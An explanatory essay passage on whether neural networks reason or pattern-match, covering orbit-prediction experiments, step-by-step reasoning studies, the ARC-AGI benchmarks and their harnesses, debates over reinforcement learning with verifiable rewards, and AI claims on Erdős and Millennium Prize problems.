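These results are a problem for Hinton's argument that a model has to understand a text to predict it well, since this network predicted orbits well without learning the law behind them. But the test was somewhat unfair. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other because it is small, so every planet in the training data followed an almost perfect ellipse. Kepler's geometry was therefore enough to predict the orbits, and learning Newton's law would not have improved the network's predictions.

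In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded the data, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and making each bin a separate token. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together. Without accurate distances, it could not have computed a force that depends on distance.

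Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to them during training, so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's forces, they also had to limit how far back it could look. The laws of motion imply that, for a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is the acceleration that gravity gives it. The next position therefore depends only on the last two positions and the force. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue the curve. One that sees only the last few positions has little curve to continue, and in these experiments it learned to represent the force.

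A transformer can learn Newton's law by predicting orbits, but these researchers already knew the law and chose the restrictions that led to it. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which restrictions to choose.

### When training leads to step-by-step reasoning

The amount of earlier text that each prediction depends on may matter for reasoning in general. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that a model learns to reason in steps when its training examples let it predict each token from a short stretch of recent text. In its account, the model relies on overall similarity to its examples when each token depends on a long stretch.

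When each symbol in a sequence depends on only a few earlier ones, a network has relatively little to learn. If there are ten symbols and each depends only on the two before it, there are at most 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 transitions to learn, but they can combine into an enormous number of long sequences. In one experiment, transformers that saw as little as one in 100 billion of the possible sequences could still reproduce more than 95% of them. If each symbol depends on everything before it, the sequences can't be reduced to a small set of transitions in this way.

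Nadgir and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. All the worked solutions listed each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". Some also included the new equation after each operation, so that the next step depended only on the latest line.

| Training examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Operations, with the new equation after each one | 97.3% |
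| Operations only | 58.7% |
| Final answer only | 56.4% |

Naming the operations without the resulting equations was hardly better than showing no working. The solutions' extra length doesn't explain the difference. On questions about stories, a model that kept a running record of who believed what got 86.6% right, compared with 43.8% for a model that described each event at similar length without the full record.

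The model that only named the operations, without writing out the equations, also gave wrong steps in 16.6% of its correct solutions. The model that wrote out the equations almost never did this, but it was worse at recovering from disruptions. In one test, each step had a 20% chance of a random operation being inserted, such as "add 5 to both sides", which the model then had to undo. The model that wrote out the equations solved 333 problems, while the other solved 473.

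This account fits the million-move Tower of Hanoi solution, in which the model received the current position before every move. It also fits the running totals that became less accurate after an early mistake.

Some evidence suggests that larger models also work in short steps. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B see only the question and the last 70 tokens of its own reasoning on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. It kept 75% of its usual accuracy, although its correct solutions ran to about 1,000 tokens. When it saw 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it solved none of the problems. On a harder test of graduate-level science, it needed the last 900 tokens to keep 75% of its usual accuracy.

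The theory predicts that a model can solve problems much longer than its training examples, but in the equation experiment, accuracy dropped considerably on problems that needed more than 12 operations, the most in the training data. These tests also measure behaviour rather than internal computation, so even the successful model may have used rough rules to carry out each step.

### Two mechanisms or one range

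Nadgir and colleagues conclude that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a spectrum. This describes the behaviour of whole systems well, but some of the mechanisms inside them are distinct. In the network that learned to add, memorising more sums would not gradually produce the trigonometry that the clocks use, and Nanda and colleagues could separate the clocks from the memorised sums and remove either one.

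The range comes from how networks combine these mechanisms. The adding network contained both mechanisms for thousands of passes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the answer "Austin" both through a stored association and through the intermediate step "Texas". A chain of reasoning can also consist of small steps that are each simple pattern matching, so a network can produce the same answer by both matching patterns and reasoning. Claim C is wrong as a general statement about neural networks because it treats the two as alternatives.

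A narrower version of the pattern-matching claim is still plausible for large language models. Researchers studying how these models answer immediately have mostly found rough rules and stored facts, with some short chains of inference. The complete procedures were found in small networks trained on a single task, and nobody has analyzed one of the strongest models of 2026 in comparable detail. All these networks also learned their rules from thousands or millions of examples, whereas a person can often work out a new rule from two or three.

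## The ARC puzzles: learning a new task from few examples

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test of this ability in 2019. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of small picture puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. Most people find them fairly easy. Language models could solve hardly any of them until late 2024, and sceptics often cited this as evidence for claim C.

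### Why skill is not enough

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system as skilled as they like at one task, even if it would do badly at another. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they had to learn the game and could use the same ability to learn other things. We can't infer this about a program whose developers supplied the skill.

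He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified form, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average, over those tasks, of

value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't contain. Priors are the part of the solution the system had before training, and experience is the relevant information it took in during training. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, but one needed ten times as much prior knowledge and experience, that one scores a tenth as high.

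Nobody can calculate this exactly, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general method can find that length. ARC is a practical substitute. Every puzzle gives only a few examples and relies on "core knowledge" that people are thought to share, such as the idea that objects persist, so the score should depend mainly on how well the solver learns. But ARC limits only the examples within each puzzle, and a laboratory can still train a model on a million similar puzzles beforehand.

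### A puzzle and its solution

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and then a new "before" grid. The solver has to produce the missing "after" grid with every cell correct. Here is a simple invented puzzle with two examples:

1. Before: a blue shape of five cells floats on the left and a red shape of three cells on the right. After: only the blue shape remains, resting on the bottom row.
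2. Before: a blue shape of two cells floats on the left and a green shape of four cells on the right. After: only the green shape remains, resting on the bottom row.

The new grid has a green shape of three cells on the left, a red shape of six cells in the middle and a blue shape of four cells on the right. Judging by the first example, the rule could be to keep the blue shape, the left-hand shape or the largest shape. The second example eliminates the first two possibilities, so the answer is the red shape alone, resting on the bottom row, although neither example kept a red shape or had one in the middle.

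### From program search to written reasoning

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In this method, people write a library of operations, such as "keep the largest shape" and "move everything down", and a program tries combinations until one reproduces all the examples. Two operations are enough for the puzzle above. But a library of 100 operations allows 100 million four-step combinations, and the search cannot find a rule that needs an operation nobody wrote.

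Language models did worse. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020. GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, although it had far more parameters and training data than the language models of 2019.

The best contest entry of 2024 scored 53.5% with test-time training. A network's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but this system trains briefly on each new puzzle before answering it. It can turn two or three examples into hundreds by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained only on ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the test answers. It trained for an hour and a half on one gaming GPU.

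Reasoning models can solve the puzzles another way. Without changing its parameters, a model can write down a possible rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. Reinforcement learning strengthens this behaviour, and grid puzzles suit that training well because a computer can check the answers. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3. The model got 75.7% of the puzzles right, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, which cost thousands of dollars a puzzle. OpenAI had included many of ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training data, but the test puzzles were hidden.

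Chollet and Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize in 2024, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or give symbols a meaning that the solver has to infer. More than 400 untrained people helped check that people could solve every puzzle. On average a puzzle took them about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the original ARC, which is now called ARC-AGI-1.

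The best systems solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By the end of the year, a team from Nvidia had reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle with test-time training and artificial practice puzzles, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20, according to ARC Prize. The best score had passed 90% by July 2026.

### Practice on similar puzzles

These scores could come from practice rather than from an ability to learn new rules. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a laboratory could automate this practice. A model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, few rules in the hidden test would be new to the model. Chollet and his colleagues believe that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

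The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files store colours as digits, and the prompt did not say which digit stood for which colour. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's code. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it was trained on millions of imitations, because the public puzzles are widely available online.

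A very small model can do well on ARC-AGI-1 through specialised training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. Training and testing together took about four hours. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, slightly more than o3's cheaper run solved of the hidden puzzles, but it can do nothing else. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't prove general intelligence. The same approach solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so this kind of training can't easily explain scores above 90% on that benchmark.

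### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help.

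The designers tried to prevent players from winning by luck or by reusing strategies from other games. They had programs press keys at random for up to a million steps, to check that random play couldn't solve any level beyond the easy first one. They also compared the games in pairs. If one program could solve both games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

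Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses for its own tests, and 55 are reserved for competitions, according to *Schema* (2026). The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a typical person needs h moves for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h / a)²

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that an AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%, not 10%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and *VISTA* (2026) explains that the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. For example, if six levels had weights from 1 to 6, a player who stopped after completing the third could score at most 6/21, or 29%.

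At release, h was the number of moves made by the second-best of ten people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest AI score, 0.37%. By April the foundation had changed h to the median number of moves among people who completed the level, which is easier to match. The best AI score was then about 0.5%.

People solved every game, but not everyone who tried a game solved it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but any estimate should be well below 100%, because people leave levels unfinished and half of those who finish a level need at least the median number of moves.

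| Version | Released | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 30 seconds a puzzle | About 20% (program search, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 300 seconds a puzzle | About 3% (May 2025) | Over 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Solved every game; average score perhaps 48% | 0.37% (at release) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

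### Astra's two scores

The two scores for Astra come from different harnesses, the software that gives a model the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of a long game instead of cutting off the beginning.

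OpenAI had complained about this difference in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see most of its earlier moves but not why it had made them, so it had to work out the game again each time. On the public games, OpenAI's own harness raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text the model wrote to about a sixth.

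ARC Prize tested Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort. Four of those levels appear here, with the total cost of each run rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
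| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Extra reasoning helped Astra little when its memory was intact. With the Standard harness, Astra surprisingly did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps.

The Standard score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. As The Next Web argues, many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. On the Standard score, the improvement from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large. The closest comparison for Astra's 99.9% is the 38.3% that Sol scored with similar memory features. That figure probably overstates Sol's performance, because it came from the public games, which were easier for Sol than the semi-private ones.

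The comparison with people is different because a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. Testing them would be unfair if they forgot everything except a page of notes after each move. The Provider Adapter gives Astra something closer to ordinary memory without giving it any information about the games. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but it is more than the human testers had to do.

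Other harnesses give the model much of what it would otherwise have to learn. ARC Prize and Duke University found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of that 97.1% reflected the builder's intelligence. The software company Agno reports that a small Google model improved from 37.33 to 96.42 on public games when given another model's notes. The small model could follow good notes, but the other model had done much of the learning.

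The software developer Strands Agents says that its general-purpose harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If this is right, a model older than Astra could already handle the games, and good memory and tools were most of what it lacked. But most such results from outsiders are unchecked. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* notes that people run their systems on public games and report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores, so a developer can adjust a harness until it works on those specific games.

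### Fewer moves, more money

ARC Prize had expected that even AI systems that could finish the games would need many more moves than people. To measure human performance, it tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. But Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that a leading model either fails to understand a game or, once it understands the rules, plays about as efficiently as people.

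The measure counts only moves, so Astra can reason for any length of time before making one. Its best run cost about $340 a game, if we divide the total by the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The move count also leaves out what Astra learned before the test, which Chollet's formula would include.

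Astra might owe a good deal to such learning. Since March, any laboratory could have studied the public games and built thousands of similar ones to train on. The official test uses different games, but a model that has practiced on many unfamiliar games may well have learned how to explore a new one, just as a person who grew up with video games may have.

Still, practice doesn't reveal the rules of a hidden game. In one game with moving guards, Astra could run code, and it wrote one program to find its way through a maze, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. It then compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Unless the hidden games leaked, its results are strong evidence against claim C as a statement about the best current systems. In the first section's terms, these systems worked out new rules from a small amount of experience. They may still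 have needed far more training than a person to become good at this.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, a definite goal, no chance, and only a few possible actions at each step. In most jobs, the same action doesn't always have the same result, and people often disagree about the goal. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can learn, and 135 small games can't represent all those skills.

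*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a broader objection to Chollet's approach, which is that defining intelligence by one class of abstract puzzle may lead researchers to measure aptitude for those puzzles instead. Psychologists face a similar problem with intelligence tests for people, but they can at least check whether people who do well on one kind of test also do well on others. Astra fails a rough version of this check, since it made a huge advance on the games but scored no higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

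### The charge of moving the goalposts

Defenders of current methods reply that sceptics chose this test themselves. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month as ARC-AGI-3, says its sceptical analysis predicts the "persistent difficulty" of ARC for large neural models. When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Chollet said that rapid improvement in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That improvement took less than six months. Anyone who cited low ARC scores as evidence against these systems should accept high scores as evidence for them.

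Accepting that doesn't mean accepting that AGI has arrived, and ARC Prize has been consistent on this point. When it released the games, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its paper defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on average across all the private games. Astra's published results are for the semi-private games, so they don't formally meet that standard, though there is little reason to expect a very different result on the private ones.

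The complaint that critics keep changing the standard is older than ARC. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics said "that's not thinking". Chollet replied in 2019 that the critics were right about such programs, because the intelligence belonged to the programmers. In his view, the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of learning a broad range of new tasks. That was a good answer for checkers programs, but it is harder to use against a system that does well on a test designed to measure learning.

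ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and people a "moving target" and replaces each test when systems catch up. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months, at least with the more generous harness. A score of 99.9% leaves no room to rank later models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* compares two of these, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, on other tests.

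Replacing a test is fair if some result would end the series. Chollet proposed one in 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. All three versions of ARC were designed around such tasks. For the next version, ARC Prize is considering how to test whether a system can improve itself or produce open-ended innovations. Most people would find those tasks very hard, so a system that failed them might still be able to learn anything an ordinary person can.

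## Mathematics: from exam questions to open problems

The designers of an ARC game know how to win it, so the solution could leak. An open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so a model that solves one can't have found the answer in its training data. This makes open problems a harder test of claim C than exams. They also bear on claim B, since developers can't tune a model to answers that nobody has. Language models had solved hardly any important open problems before 2026. Much of the progress since then probably came from a training method that rewards answers a computer can check, and researchers disagree about how much this method adds.

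### Training on answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works only on tasks where a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. For an equation, the program compares the final number with the known solution. For computer code, it runs tests. Researchers call the model before this training the base model. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, a training step goes as follows:

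1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software computes an advantage for each attempt, (r − mean) / standard deviation, which compares it with the other attempts at the same problem. If two of the eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempts get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.
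4. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the correct attempts become more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

The computer repeats this for many thousands of problems. The checking program doesn't evaluate the reasoning, so a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number gets the same reward as a sound one. If all eight attempts fail, each gets an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

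### New abilities or better odds

A model trained this way learns only from problems it already solves now and then. The training may therefore create no new abilities and only make existing ones more reliable. To find out, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since nobody knows p, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

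pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The models with reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts.

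This can happen, for example, if the base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, and training raises that chance to 90% on seven of them but lowers it to 0.01% on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5% on average and the trained model scores 63%. With 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model will average only about 71%.

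Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions the base model could already produce, and makes its attempts less varied. That fits Qwen's gains from training with random rewards. In their experiments, training on solutions written by a stronger model did add new abilities.

With many attempts, though, lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Luck doesn't explain all of the base models' correct answers, because Yue and colleagues checked some of the models' reasoning by hand and found sound solutions among them.

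In other experiments, training produced abilities that the base model did not seem to have. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of programming puzzles based on the game Manufactoria. The base model, a small version of Qwen, made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and failed all 12,800, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%. After training in stages, which began with partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests, it solved all the puzzles. Without partial credit, a model that never succeeds would have nothing to learn from.

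*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller gain for a model that solves mazes shown as pictures. The trained model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, while the base model solved none, even with 512 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

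The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), training first raises the probability of tokens the model already favours, which narrows the range of problems it can solve. If training continues after those probabilities stabilise, it can start to raise the probability of promising tokens that were unlikely at first, and the range grows again. Researchers who stop training early would see only the narrowing.

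*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the two positions look less opposed. It argues that training improves simple skills, which then combine into solutions the base model never produced. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the accuracy per step to 95%, the model will solve it 60% of the time. Yue and colleagues could fairly object that the base model would also have solved it with enough attempts. But on a problem with 30 steps, the base model would succeed about once in a billion attempts and the trained model 21% of the time. The same improvement therefore looks like better odds on short problems but like a new ability on long ones, and proofs of open problems are usually long.

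### From contests to research questions

In mid-2024, AI systems still had trouble with high school mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. By early 2025, reasoning models did well in contests that count only the final answer, but they could rarely write a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave several of them the six problems of that year's US olympiad shortly after the contest, and experts marked the full solutions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the points, and every other model got less than 5%. The models often skipped steps or asserted claims without proving them, as we might expect from training that rewards only final answers.

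Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its model's. OpenAI's model had about as much time as the students and used no internet or other tools, according to a forum thread from the Lean community (2025).

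FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems from Epoch AI, is harder. Its top level, Tier 4, had 50 research-level problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The errors don't explain the low scores of 2025, because a perfect model would still have scored about 58% on the old Tier 4 if errors were as common there as in FrontierMath overall.

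Another possible objection to FrontierMath is that OpenAI funded the original problems and received access to most of them, as Epoch AI discloses. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but a good score on problems with known answers always leaves room for this kind of doubt.

First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, removed some of that doubt. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. OpenAI tried all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Human review becomes a bottleneck when there are hundreds of proofs to check.

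### Erdős problems

Most early claims that AI had solved open problems involved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of them on his website. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this a dramatic misinterpretation, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done something useful by retrieving existing papers with solutions he had missed, but it hadn't solved the problems itself.

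Later solutions were new. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) credits AI with a significant autonomous contribution to Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results in mathematics and computer science, from an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. But OpenAI had also tried other problems without success and didn't say how many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called the total number tried "the missing number".

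*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures. Bloom chose them from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline library of papers dated up to 2022. No solution to any of the conjectures was known when the models finished training.

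A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports that further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
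| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7, in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture.

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Most of the other 63 conjectures had two to five attempts each, all of which failed. Astra's score of 3% may understate its mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project in itself. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

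Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions came from a large release by OpenAI that month.

### What was new in the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of a fluid:

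∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is an external force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup.

The institute's official description gives four versions of the problem, and a proof of any one would settle it. In versions A and B, a flow without an outside force always stays smooth. In versions C and D, a blowup can happen, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D for a fluid that starts at rest and has finite energy throughout.

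A blowup is easy to produce if any force is allowed. We can write down a flow that speeds up to infinity, put it into the equation and solve for the force f. But f will usually become infinite too, so the fluid reaches infinite speed only because we pushed it infinitely hard. The hard part is finding a flow whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms all grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

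Much of the approach already existed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a technique that adds up infinitely many layers of flow, each of them smooth. By 2023 they had used it to prove a blowup for the Euler equations, which are the same equations without viscosity, but their force was not smooth. An infinite sum of smooth things can easily be rough. For example, the terms of

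sin x + sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + …

shrink fast enough for the sum to stay between −2 and 2. But their slopes at x = 0 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the sum has no finite slope there.

The new step was to keep the force smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI's written proof uses a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up.

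People at OpenAI also contributed. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents, moved agents from other problems once one group had solved a version of the Euler problem, and used another program to pass the best ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the project began. The agents could read the earlier papers in a stored copy of the internet.

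OpenAI had started this work after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems. It later traced the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been using OpenAI's models, among others, to work on closely related questions. They alleged that OpenAI had drawn on their data and ideas. OpenAI denied this, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If so, part of the new step may have come from people, although OpenAI points out that the proofs differ greatly.

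### What has been checked

When Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check that the code proves the right thing. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions. The formal statement must match the real problem, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must pass independent checkers.

The page applies these conditions to the most famous result so far, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Their positions determine how far the number of primes strays from its average. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Dozens of people compiled it. Volunteers compared its statement with the one that experts had already vetted for Lean's mathematical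 library, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. A day later, the two communities certified it as correct.

The table gives the state of the main claims at the beginning of December 2026.

| Claim | What has been checked, and by whom | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force (OpenAI, 8 September) | Lean accepts the proof; a Cambridge team thinks that the code contains a real solution | The code and the written proof don't match |
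| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, 6 October) | Lean versions exist for about 42% of the main results | Formal proofs, and mostly outside review, for the rest |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, 26 October) | Five physicists, convened by OpenAI, checked that the Lean statement fits the problem | The written proof, which OpenAI has not published |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both statement and proof | An explanation that people can follow |
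| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November) | No outside check reported | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

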